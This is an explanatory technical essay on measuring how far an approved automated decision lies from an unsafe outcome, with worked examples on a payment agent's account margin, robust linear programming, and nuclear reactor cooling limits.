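# Testing how close an automated decision is to an unsafe outcome

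## What it means for an approved action to be close to an unsafe one

Organisations let software approve many actions that a person used to sign off, such as a payment, a production schedule, a steering command or the release of a new AI model. The software usually returns only a yes, which doesn't show how much a price, a speed, a sensor reading or a fact in the request would have to change before the same action became unacceptable. Two approved actions can look alike in a log even though one would remain acceptable under any plausible change and the other would become unacceptable if a single figure were slightly off.

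Engineers and mathematicians have long worked on measuring this difference, mostly in separate fields and under different names. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers many of the methods for autonomous systems, from searching for failures by sampling to formal methods. A small example with a bank account can introduce the ideas behind these methods.

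### A payment of $4,200

A company lets a software agent pay suppliers up to $5,000 per payment. The company's account holds $10,000, and the balance must not fall below $5,000. One morning the agent approves a payment of $4,200. Later that day, the bank will collect $600 in direct debits. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence about each transaction, describes a similar procurement agent that has limits of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month and makes a payment of $3,800.

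The *approved action* is the payment together with the values that held when the agent allowed it. Its *parameters* are the parts that can vary. Here we vary only the amount and the debits, and keep the opening balance and the recipient fixed. The account will end the day with $10,000 − $4,200 − $600 = $5,200. The *margin*, the amount by which this balance exceeds the required minimum, is $200. Each extra dollar of payment or debits reduces the margin by one dollar, and engineers call this rate the *sensitivity*. The *unsafe region* is every combination of payment and debits that adds up to more than $5,000.

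This payment has two relevant boundaries. The *rule boundary* is where the agent switches from allowing to refusing. It lies at $5,000, which is $800 above the approved amount. The *harm boundary* is where the outcome becomes unacceptable. With $600 of debits pending, it lies at $4,400, only $200 above the approved amount. A reviewer who has only the agent's log will see a margin of $800, but the actual margin is $200. The agent would have approved any amount between $4,400 and $5,000, and the account would then have fallen below its minimum balance.

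### A correct gate with an incomplete policy

This can happen without any malfunction. A *boundary test* checks a case just to one side of a rule's boundary. For example, a tester might submit a payment of $4,999 and expect approval, then one of $5,001 and expect refusal. The agent passes both tests, but neither involves the debits.

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) prove that their gate for AI agents blocks every action that breaks the encoded policy and allows every action that satisfies it and stays under a risk ceiling. They add that this is "not a claim that the encoded policy is complete". They also show that the chance of an unsafe approval is at most the chance that the gate received inaccurate information about the situation plus the chance that the information was accurate and the gate still approved an unsafe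 action. Their guarantee covers only decisions based on accurate information.

A case in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in companies, shows how an agent can get the facts wrong. A supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The authority table that the assistant would naturally open first gives a limit of 100,000, but a later notice cut the limit to 50,000, effective four days before the request. The payment is therefore 13,600 below the old limit and 36,400 above the current one, and the assistant cannot tell this from the wording of the request. The company in the bank example has a different problem. Its agent has every fact that its policy mentions, but the policy does not mention debits.

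*SoK* (2026), a review of payments between AI agents on blockchains, points out that authorisation rules constrain single transactions but not cumulative spending, so a series of valid payments can together exceed the intended limit. If the agent sends a second $4,200 on the same day, that payment is also $800 under the limit for a single payment, but the account is left with $1,000.

### Measuring the distance

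So far only the amount has moved. Once the debits can move as well, there are many ways to reach the harm boundary, and the *distance to the unsafe region* is the size of the smallest change that gets there. (Strictly, the change must go a cent further, since a balance of exactly $5,000 is still allowed.)

For a straight boundary there is a formula. Write the parameters as a list x = (4,200, 600) and the boundary as a·x = b, where a = (1, 1) holds the sensitivities, b = 5,000, and a·x means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. Here a·x = 4,800. Then

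distance = |b − a·x| ÷ (dual norm of a).

A norm measures the size of a change. The *dual norm* of a is the largest shift in a·x that a change of size one can produce. The gap is 200, so the smallest change that closes it has size 200 divided by the dual norm. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) prove this formula for a family of norms that includes the three below. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) credits the use of the dual norm to a 1999 work by Mangasarian.

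| Size of a change | Dual norm of (1, 1) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All dollar changes added up | 1 (the larger entry) | $200 |
| Ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 1.41 (√2) | $141 |
| The largest single change, so that both may move equally | 2 (the sum of the entries) | $100 |

All three figures can describe the same event. If the payment turns out to be $4,300 and the debits $700, the account lands exactly on its floor. Each amount has changed by $100, so the sum of the changes is $200, the straight-line distance is $141, and the largest single change is $100. None of these figures is more correct than the others. The sum suits cases where a single error of limited size could fall on either item, and the largest single change suits cases where each item could be wrong by up to the same amount, regardless of the other. The choice of norm also determines the shape of the *perturbation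 set*, the collection of changes that a test considers possible.

Dollars may be the wrong unit for the margin. Suppose the amount is fixed and the debits vary from day to day with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of $300. The margin is then 200 ÷ 300 = 0.67 standard deviations. If the debits followed a normal distribution around $600, they would breach the floor on about one such day in four. Reactor engineers similarly compare margins with uncertainty. The formula also works when both parameters are rescaled. If the amount typically varies by $50, the sensitivities per unit of typical variation become 50 and 300, and the debits and amount together breach the floor when both rise by 200 ÷ 350 = 0.57 of their usual variation.

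A distance means very little without its unit, and a careless choice of scale can hide the danger. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that variables with large values can dominate a measure of robustness. Putting all variables on a common scale helps, but it requires their ranges, which testers may not know in advance. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, notes that a displacement that is small against a robot arm's full range of movement can be large against the margin for a grasp. Similarly, a $250 error is only 5% of the agent's payment limit but more than the whole margin on the account.

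### Several limits at once

The payment must not exceed the agent's limit or take the account below its floor. If both parameters may move equally, the payment is $800 from the limit and $100 from the floor, so its overall distance is the smaller figure, $100. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the same reasoning for classifiers that choose among many labels, where an attacker will aim for the nearest boundary.

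Averaging the margins would be a mistake. If the debits came to $850, the payment would still be $800 inside the agent's limit, but the account would end $50 below its floor. The average margin would be $375, which looks safe. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) gives a short proof that a weighted score cannot in general replace a list of conditions that must each hold, because high enough scores on the other conditions can always outweigh one failure. The only fix is to block any action that fails a condition, and a system that does this is no longer just a weighted score.

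Payment systems sometimes combine rules in a more permissive way. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by AI agents, a payment must pass all eight checks under a given policy, but an agent may have several active policies, and approval under any one of them is enough. If the company's agent is given an emergency policy with a cap of $8,000 alongside its ordinary one, its rule boundary moves out to $8,000, while the harm boundary stays where it was. Adding a policy this way can never shrink the set of payments the agent will approve, which is presumably why the protocol requires a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

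Sometimes harm occurs only when several limits are broken together, but the smallest-distance rule assumes that breaking one is enough. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must not be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Two aircraft at the same height and a mile apart satisfy this requirement because the large horizontal margin makes up for the lack of a vertical one. A tester therefore has to know whether the prohibited outcome requires one failure or several together before combining distances.

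### Searching from above, proving from below

When a system has two parameters and a straight boundary, testers can calculate the distance to the boundary with a division. Most real systems are too complicated for that, so testers have to find upper and lower bounds on the distance.

*Falsification* means searching for a change that makes the action unsafe. Suppose a tester doesn't know the formula and has only a simulator of the account. She raises the debits by $400, and the balance ends at $4,800, which is too low. The distance, measured as the sum of the changes, is therefore at most $400. She then tries $250, and the balance again ends too low, so the distance is at most $250. Each unsafe change she finds gives only an upper bound, because a smaller one may exist.

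*Verification* means proving that no change within a given size makes the action unsafe. If payment and debits together rise by no more than $150, the balance cannot end below $5,050. This argument covers infinitely many cases and shows that the distance is more than $150. The true value therefore lies between $150 and $250, and further searches and proofs can narrow the interval. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with built-in guarantees, points out that a verifier that always finds a counterexample when one exists could in theory approximate the distance ever more closely by repeatedly halving the interval.

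Brau and colleagues concentrate on a kind of proof that takes less computation. It divides the margin by an upper limit on the sensitivity (the Lipschitz constant of their title), which gives a guaranteed distance even where the boundary is not straight. This distance can be shorter than the real one. For example, an analyst who cannot rule out bank charges might assume that each dollar of change costs the account up to $1.25. The guaranteed distance is then 200 ÷ 1.25 = $160, although the real distance is $200. The gap is often much larger for neural networks, because the simple way to bound the sensitivity of a whole network is to multiply the bounds for its layers, and the product tends to be far too large. Exact methods avoid this underestimate but can require very heavy computation. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes how an analyst can use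 an optimisation solver to search for a damaging change. Any solution is a genuine counterexample, and if none exists, the model is provably robust for the stated perturbation set. For common types of network, the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

A search that finds no failures establishes neither bound. The tester could run a hundred simulations with debits between $500 and $790, get a hundred passes, and stop $10 short of the boundary. Such searches still have some value, and Corso and colleagues accept that confidence grows with further sampling. If the tester drew the debits at random from their real distribution, 300 passes in a row would give her 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such days end badly. But that only limits how often failures occur, and the nearest one could still be a few dollars away. Research on attacks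 against neural networks gives reason for caution. Brau and colleagues recount that researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that held against the known attacks but later failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

A proof can also concern the wrong boundary. Brau and colleagues stress that the kind of guarantee they describe shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. For the payment agent, it is easy to prove that the decision to approve $4,200 stays the same if the amount increases by up to $800. The proof is sound, but the account goes below its floor once the increase passes $200. Anyone who uses such a result in a *safety case* (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) should state which boundary it refers to.

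### One change at a time, or several together

The most common way to test sensitivity is to change one parameter, reset it, and then change the next. Suppose the amount and the debits may each turn out $150 higher than expected. Raising only the amount, to $4,350, or only the debits, to $750, leaves a balance of $5,050, so both tests pass. But if both increases happen on the same day, the balance ends at $4,900.

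In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) represent the possible values of three parameters as a cube, with the expected values at its centre. A tester who moves one parameter at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the points tested lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten parameters, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the rest goes untested. The worst combinations tend to be in the corners, and ten parameters give 1,024 corners but only 20 ways to move a single parameter to an extreme.

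Saltelli and colleagues allow one exception, for models shown to be linear. The bank account is such a model, and the single tests contained enough information to judge the pair. Each $150 increase used $150 of the $200 margin, so both together would use $300 and exceed it. The mistake was assuming that two increases that passed separately would also pass together.

When effects interact, even adding up the results of separate tests gives the wrong margin. Suppose that the bank charges $50 whenever the day's outgoings exceed $4,900. Raising either the amount or the debits by $80 brings outgoings to $4,880, which incurs no charge and leaves a margin of $120. By addition, both increases together should leave a margin of $40. But outgoings then reach $4,960, the bank charges $50, and the balance ends at $4,990, which is $10 below the minimum. A tester would discover this only by trying the combination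 or knowing about the charge.

Robust optimisation, a branch of mathematical planning, deals with such combinations before approval by choosing an action that stays within its limits for every change in the perturbation set. For the account without the charge, if both figures could be up to $150 too low, that would have meant sending no more than $4,100.

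## Production plans: how small data errors break an approved solution

The payment of $4,200 happened to be close to its limit. Production plans are usually close to their limits because planners use software to find the most profitable plan, which normally uses up some resource completely.

Much of this software solves *linear programmes*. The planner lists the quantities to choose, such as kilograms to buy or batches to make. Profit is a weighted sum of these quantities, and each limit, for example on money, labour or materials, applies to another weighted sum of them. A plan is *feasible* if it respects every limit. The solver returns the feasible plan with the highest profit, and the company usually treats that plan as approved.

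### A drug company with no spare ingredient

The first worked example in *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) concerns an invented drug company, and it also appears in *Robust Linear Optimization* by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. The company has $100,000 to spend and needs an active agent, which it can extract from two raw materials. A kilogram of material I costs $100 and contains 0.01 grams of the agent. A kilogram of material II costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. A gram of agent therefore costs $10,000 from material I and $9,995 from material II. A batch of the more profitable drug needs half a gram of agent, costs $700 to make excluding raw material, and sells for $6,200.

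In the solver's plan, the company buys only material II. It buys 438.8 kilograms, makes 17.55 batches and earns $8,820. The plan spends the whole budget and uses all of the agent. If some of both were left over, the company could make and earn a little more. Profit in a linear programme rises at a constant rate as the plan moves in a profitable direction, so the best plan lies where limits block any further gain. Other limits may still have room, and here the company has labour and equipment hours to spare, but it has no margin on the agent.

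The agent content of the raw materials is uncertain by 0.5% either way for material I and 2% for material II. If material II contains 2% less agent than expected, the company can't make all the planned batches. Even if it makes as many as it can, its profit falls by more than a fifth, to about $6,900.

A more cautious planner would compare the materials at the lowest agent content within the stated errors. At that content, a gram of agent costs $10,050 from material I and $10,199 from material II. Buying only material I gives 17.47 batches and a profit of $8,295 for any true content within the stated errors. That is $525, or 6%, less than the first plan's calculated profit. The solver had selected material II because its agent was 0.05% cheaper per gram, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty about either material.

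### Ninety test problems

An invented example can't show how often this happens. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski looked for the same weakness in 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test solvers. The collection doesn't give the accuracy of its figures, so they needed a rule for choosing which ones to change.

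In their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe how they chose which coefficients to treat as uncertain. They excluded every coefficient in an equation. They also excluded numbers that can be written as a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, because a coefficient such as 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem. They treated the rest, such as 8.598819, as measurements or forecasts that nobody could know to seven digits. They then took the optimal plan from a commercial solver, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the plan stayed within its limits.

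Ben-Tal and colleagues report that in 13 of the 90 problems, the plan broke at least one limit by more than 50% of the limit's required value. The violation exceeded 100% in six of these 13 problems and reached 210,000% in one called PILOT4.

Limit 372 in PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 limits, shows where such percentages come from. It requires a weighted sum of quantities to be at least 23.387. At the optimal plan, one term adds 104,958 to the sum and seven others subtract 104,935, which leaves almost exactly the required amount. The large positive term has a coefficient of 1, which the study treats as exact. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum falls by 0.1% of 104,935, or about 105, which is roughly 450% of the required value.

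The 2002 survey gives the error behind the 450% figure as 0.01% and the book gives it as 0.1%, but only 0.1% fits the coefficients. Errors of 0.01% could make this limit fall short by at most about 45%, so the 210,000% figure must belong to a different limit in the same problem.

The worst case requires all seven errors to be harmful at once, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1%. The plan broke the limit in half of them, as expected with no margin and errors equally likely in either direction. In 18% of the draws, the shortfall was more than 150% of the required value. They report an average shortfall of 125%, which fits the coefficients only if it covers just the draws in which the plan broke the limit.

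The percentages can mislead because they divide the shortfall by the required value, which makes them enormous when that value is a small difference between large amounts. Whether a shortfall of 105 would matter depends on what the limit represents, which the study doesn't examine. The study does show that a solver can report a plan as feasible to many decimal places when the data support only three or four.

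### Building the errors into a limit

Robust optimisation replaces each limit with a stricter one, called the *robust counterpart*, that accounts for the errors. For a single limit, we can derive it in a few lines.

The limit has the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, where the x's are the planned quantities and the a's are recorded coefficients that may be wrong. The true value of each coefficient is aⱼ + δⱼζⱼ, where δⱼ is the largest error the planner wants to cover and ζⱼ is the fraction of that error that occurs. The errors add δ₁ζ₁x₁ + … + δₙζₙxₙ to the left side, so the plan must leave room for the largest value this sum can take.

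Suppose every ζⱼ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, regardless of the others. This gives a *box* as the perturbation set. Each term is largest when its error has the harmful sign, and then equals δⱼ|xⱼ|. The robust counterpart is

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ|) ≤ b.

The part in brackets is a buffer. A planner can remove the absolute values by replacing each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and requiring −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, which leaves an ordinary linear programme. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that A. L. Soyster studied this version in 1973.

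The box allows for every coefficient being wrong by its full amount in the harmful direction, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent. An *ellipsoid* excludes such extreme combinations by requiring ζ₁² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω², where the planner chooses Ω. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible increase is then Ω times √(δ₁²x₁² + … + δₙ²xₙ²), which replaces the buffer above. Both buffers are dual norms, as in the distance formula for the bank account. The ellipsoid leads to a conic quadratic programme, which is a little harder to solve than a linear one but still practical for large problems.

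If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations δⱼ, the chance of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Ω²/2), or about one in a million when Ω = 5.24. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend this interpretation only where there are strong reasons to believe the errors are random and large ones are very rare.

The size of the buffer depends on the plan, so the solver can shrink it by choosing different quantities. The cautious drug company did this by switching to the material with the smaller relative error, which required less spare agent than material II would have.

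### A budget for errors

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed another way to avoid the full box. The planner chooses a number Γ, the *budget of uncertainty*, and requires the plan to respect the limit even if any Γ coefficients are off by their maximum error. The buffer is then the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|. Setting Γ = 0 gives no protection, and setting Γ = n gives the full box. The resulting problem is still a linear programme.

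More than Γ coefficients may be wrong, but Bertsimas and Sim show that the chance of breaking the limit is still at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With n = 100 uncertain coefficients and Γ = 30, the bound is exp(−900/200) = exp(−4.5), or about 0.011.

To prove the bound, let each error be a random fraction ζⱼ of its allowed size. If the errors exceed the buffer, then by algebra a sum w₁ζ₁ + … + wₙζₙ must exceed Γ, where every weight wⱼ lies between 0 and 1. For any positive θ, the probability that the sum exceeds Γ is at most the average of exp(θ × the sum) divided by exp(θΓ). When the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than assumed, that ratio is at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). Setting θ = Γ/n minimizes this last expression and gives the bound.

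To compare the buffers, suppose a factory's limit on machine hours has 100 uncertain coefficients, and each could add up to one hour.

| Perturbation set | Buffer | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 100 hours | 0, if no error is larger than assumed |
| Ellipsoid with Ω = 3 | 30 hours | 0.011 |
| Budget with Γ = 30 | 30 hours | 0.011 |

The ellipsoid uses the largest errors for δⱼ, and the bound exp(−Ω²/2) then holds under the same three assumptions. The bound is conservative. If every error were exactly one hour, up or down with equal probability, the true chance of exceeding a 30-hour buffer would be about one in a thousand.

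Independence is the most important of these assumptions. If one badly calibrated meter makes all 100 coefficients half an hour too low, the factory needs 50 extra hours and exceeds its buffer by 20. The bound also covers only one limit. For a plan with 50 such limits, adding the bounds shows only that the probability of breaking at least one is at most 0.55.

Ben-Tal and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty with probabilities. PILOT4 describes a particular problem whose true data are fixed, even if nobody knows them exactly. An analyst may know how often an instrument misreads a known quantity, but she needs the distribution of true values given the reading, which may not even make sense for a single problem. In their view, she can usually say only that the true values lie in some interval around the recorded ones. That is enough to support a perturbation set but not a figure such as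 0.011.

Ben-Tal and colleagues state three conditions for a robust plan: the planner must fix every quantity before learning the true data, can't tolerate any violation while the data stay inside the perturbation set, and takes no responsibility for data outside it. The first condition is often too strict, because a factory can test a delivery before it decides how many batches to make. *The Concept of Inverse Robustness* (Berthold, Heller and Seidel, 2022) describes *adjustable* robust optimisation, which lets the planner set some quantities after such a test.

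### What protection cost

Bertsimas and Sim called the loss that a planner accepts in return for protection the *price of robustness*. It varied widely between the studies.

| Problem | Errors covered | Result on paper without protection | Result with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | 0.5% or 2% in agent content | $8,820 profit | $8,295 profit |
| NETLIB | 0.1% in uncertain coefficients | Optimal value | Less than 1% worse in every problem |
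| Antenna | 0.1% in each of 40 settings | 0.018 unwanted signal | 0.065 with an ellipsoid, 0.110 with a box |
| Load-bearing frame | Small unplanned loads | 1.000 flexibility under the main load | 1.002 |

The NETLIB result is surprisingly good, possibly because large planning problems often have many plans of nearly equal value, some of them further from the limits. But protecting against larger errors makes the plans worse. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski allowed errors of 1%, 27 of the original plans broke a limit badly, and the protected plans had results up to 10% worse in some problems.

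The antenna and the frame come from the 2002 survey. On paper, the protected antenna was several times worse than the original, with an unwanted signal of 0.065 instead of 0.018. But the original achieved 0.018 only with perfect settings. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski applied random errors of up to 0.1%, its unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536, while the protected designs barely changed. For the frame, small unplanned loads raised the original design's flexibility from 1 to more than 3,360, but the protected design's only to 1.003.

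The third column of the table is therefore a poor baseline, because it gives the results that the unprotected designs would achieve with perfect data, which nobody expects. A fairer comparison would apply the same data errors to both designs. Protection would then often worsen the results by less than the table suggests, or even improve them. With protection, the drug company earns $525 less if material II contains exactly what the supplier states, but about $1,400 more if it contains 2% less.

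### The error one plan can take, and the error any plan can take

So far the planner has chosen the size of the errors in advance. A reviewer with an approved plan will more often want to know how large the errors could be before the plan breaks a limit. An optimal plan can usually tolerate no error at all, as in the drug example, but another plan for the same problem might tolerate much larger errors.

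The *radius of robust feasibility* is the largest data error for which at least one plan still meets every limit, whatever the true data are within that error. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li, 2020) gives an example that minimizes a single quantity x. The limits are 2x ≤ 0 and −x − 3 ≤ 0, so x must lie between −3 and 0, and the best choice is −3.

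Each limit contains a coefficient and a constant, (2, 0) in one limit and (−1, −3) in the other. If each pair may be wrong by a straight-line distance of up to r, the left side of a limit can rise by up to r√(x² + 1), by the same reasoning as for the ellipsoid. The plan x therefore tolerates any error up to its smaller margin divided by √(x² + 1).

| Plan x | Margins | Largest error this plan tolerates |
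|---|---|---|
| −3 (optimal) | 6 and 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 4 and 1 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 2 and 2 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 1 and 2.5 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0 and 3 | 0 |

The radius of robust feasibility is √2, or about 1.41, and only x = −1 achieves it. The solver returned the optimal plan, which has a distance of zero, even though the data allow a distance of up to 1.41. A reviewer who looked only at the optimal plan might mistakenly blame the data.

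For larger problems, trying out plans one by one isn't practical. In *Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs with Uncertain Data*, Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2013) prove an exact formula for the radius when the limits are linear. Each limit can be written as a·x ≥ b, and its numbers (a, b) treated as a point. The radius is the distance from the origin to the set made up of all weighted averages of these points and every point directly below those averages. In the example, the points are (−2, 0) and (1, −3). The nearest point on the line between them is (−1, −1), which is √2 from the origin, as before.

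The radius can also be zero. Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li show this with the limits x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which together mean x = 0. Any error in the coefficients and constants, however small, can make every plan violate at least one limit. Equations with inexact data generally have this problem, which helps explain why Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated the coefficients of equations as certain. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* cites a 2003 finding by Ordóñez and Freund that 71% of NETLIB problems are ill-posed, which roughly means that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make the problem unsolvable. Unlike the 13 failures out of 90, which concern particular plans, this finding concerns the problems themselves.

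A planner may want a plan between the two extremes that is both profitable and reasonably safe. Berthold and colleagues reverse the usual procedure by having the planner first decide how much profit to give up or extra cost to accept. The method then finds the plan that covers the largest errors within that allowance. In the example, a planner willing to move one unit from the optimum would choose x = −2 and cover errors of up to 0.45. With an allowance of two units she would reach x = −1, and a larger allowance would add no protection.

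### Why the solver's own sensitivity report does not help

Most solvers print a sensitivity report, which planners can easily mistake for a measure of these distances. Part of the report lists *shadow prices*, the amount the best achievable profit would change if a limit moved by one unit. For the drug company, the shadow price of money is about 8.8 cents, so one more dollar of budget would add about 8.8 cents of profit. This is useful when deciding whether to borrow, but it doesn't show what happens if the raw material is weak.

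The other part, *ranging*, gives how far a single number can change before a different set of limits determines the best plan. Here, the report would show that buying only material II remains the best strategy unless its agent content falls by more than 0.05%, when the company would switch to material I. But the best quantities change as soon as the content does. If the content is 0.03% too low, it is still within the range, but the approved 17.55 batches are already impossible.

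Both parts assume that the planner learns the new data and solves the problem again, but an approved plan stays the same when its data turn out to be wrong. Standard ranging also changes only one number at a time, so it misses the combinations that broke the limit in PILOT4.

### When the starting estimate may be poor

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed *info-gap decision theory* for situations in which planners can't say how large the errors might be. It starts from an estimate and surrounds it with ever larger sets of possible errors. The planner also sets a minimum acceptable result. The *robustness* of a decision is the size of the largest set in which the decision always achieves at least that result:

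robustness(decision, minimum) = the largest α such that result(decision, u) ≥ minimum for every u within α of the estimate.

Suppose the drug company requires a profit of at least $8,000 and makes as many of the planned batches as the available agent allows. The original plan meets this requirement until the agent content of material II falls 0.85% below its estimate, and the cautious plan meets it until the content of material I falls 0.81% below. By this measure the original plan is slightly more robust. But the estimate for material II is less certain. The original plan can withstand a shortfall of only 0.42 times the stated uncertainty for material II, while the cautious plan can withstand 1.61 times the stated uncertainty for material I. The cautious plan is more robust by this second measure, so the ranking depends on how the planner scales the uncertainty sets.

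The score also depends on the estimate. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, objects that the method examines only the area around the estimate, even though people use it precisely when the estimate may be badly wrong. The search moves outwards until it reaches the first unacceptable result, so nothing beyond that point affects the score. A decision that fails only in one small region near the estimate will therefore score worse than one that works near the estimate but fails almost everywhere else. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a version of older worst-case models, not the new theory its supporters claim.

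Ben-Haim and other supporters reply that the estimate is the best information available, and that starting from it doesn't assume the truth lies nearby. The sets have no upper limit, so the planner doesn't have to name a worst case, which older worst-case methods require. They also recommend comparing decisions across many minimum results instead of relying on one score.

These replies support using the method to organise a choice, but they do not answer the central objection. Even when the required profit varies, every distance is still measured from the same estimate, and a different estimate could reverse the ranking. The same is true of any distance measured from recorded data. The recorded value is a reasonable centre for a raw material with a laboratory certificate, but a planner estimating demand for a product that nobody has sold before would do better to repeat the calculation from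 several quite different estimates.

### Planners that learn

Companies are also beginning to use neural networks that learn to build a plan step by step, for example by choosing the next customer on a delivery route. A dispatcher might ask what would have to change for the network to choose a different customer. Researchers call such a change a *counterfactual*. A careless search for one can produce a nonsensical situation, such as a customer who orders a negative quantity or a delivery window that closes before it opens.

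In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi (2026) accepts a counterfactual only if the changed problem is still valid. For each decision, the method draws 128 random changes to the input and keeps the smallest one that passes quick arithmetic checks and alters the network's choice. A separate constraint solver then checks whether the changed problem meets every requirement for a valid instance. If the solver runs out of time, the method rejects the change.

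Afifi tested 384 decisions on each of three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Decisions for which the search found a change | Changes the solver certified |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes with time windows and vehicle capacities | 344 | 344 |
| Prize-collecting routes with a travel limit | 315 | 281 |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 59 | 59 |

When Afifi ran the same random search without the filtering, only 19.3% of the candidate changes passed even the arithmetic checks. An analyst who used the unfiltered results could report a very short distance to a situation that can't occur.

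Each certified change gives an upper bound on the distance to a different decision. The search found no such change for 325 scheduling decisions, so those have no bound. The certificate applies to the changed problem, not to the original plan. The network may switch between two customers only because both are good choices, and the original route would then still work after the change. To measure the distance to a failed delivery, the dispatcher would have to keep the approved route and search for the smallest change in demand or travel time that overloads a vehicle or makes it late.

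## Reactor cooling: measuring a safety margin against its uncertainty

A nuclear reactor's licence sets the highest power at which the operator may run it. Running at that power is the approved action, and it is acceptable only if simulated accidents stay within certain limits. The production plans had uncertain data but simple arithmetic. For a reactor accident, the calculation is uncertain too, because it has to model boiling water, swelling metal and falling pressure. Engineers can't check the calculation by breaking the main pipe of a working power station, so they compare the margin between the predicted result and the limit with the uncertainty in their prediction.

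The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes, called *cladding*. Water flows between the tubes. In a *loss-of-coolant accident*, a pipe breaks and water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, and emergency systems have to cool it before the cladding breaks up. If the reactor was running at higher power before the accident, they have more of this heat to remove.

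### The limits in US law

The US limits are in section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46). The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* gives the text as it stood on 17 July 2026. The highest calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. Hydrogen production is also limited, and the core must keep a shape that water can cool for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

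The temperature and oxidation limits are substitutes for the outcome that regulators want to prevent, which is fuel falling into a heap that water can't cool. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, says that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, chose the limits in 1973 so that the cladding would stay intact enough to hold the pellets. The rule boundary of 2,200 °F can therefore differ from the harm boundary, which is wherever the cladding would actually break up.

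Operators must also report any error in their accident models, or change to them, that affects the calculated temperature. They must do so at least once a year, and within 30 days if the effect exceeds 50 °F. The 30-day deadline also applies when several smaller effects add up to more than 50 °F, counting increases and decreases alike. For example, if correcting one error raises the calculated temperature by 30 °F and correcting another lowers it by 30 °F, the operator has 60 °F of changes to report, even though the temperature is unchanged overall.

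The 50 °F threshold is the same whether a plant's calculated temperature is 1,500 °F or 2,100 °F. The regulator can use it to judge how much the calculation has shifted, but someone still has to compare the shift with the plant's margin. If a correction takes the result past a limit, the operator must immediately propose steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

### Pessimistic and realistic calculations

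An operator can calculate the temperature in two ways. The older method follows Appendix K of the regulations, which requires pessimistic assumptions. For example, the analyst must assume that decay heat is 20% higher than in a 1971 standard, and that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power unless the operator can show that its power measurements are more accurate. If the calculated temperature is still below 2,200 °F, the reactor passes. But a result of 2,100 °F doesn't show how much of it comes from the pessimistic assumptions, so the real margin is unknown.

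Since 1988, operators have also been able to use a *best-estimate-plus-uncertainty* calculation. The analyst models the accident as realistically as possible, compares the model with experiments, estimates the uncertainty in the result, and shows a "high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. In US practice, this means 95%. German analysts use a similar criterion, which requires a probability of at least 95% that the temperature stays below 1,200 °C (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*).

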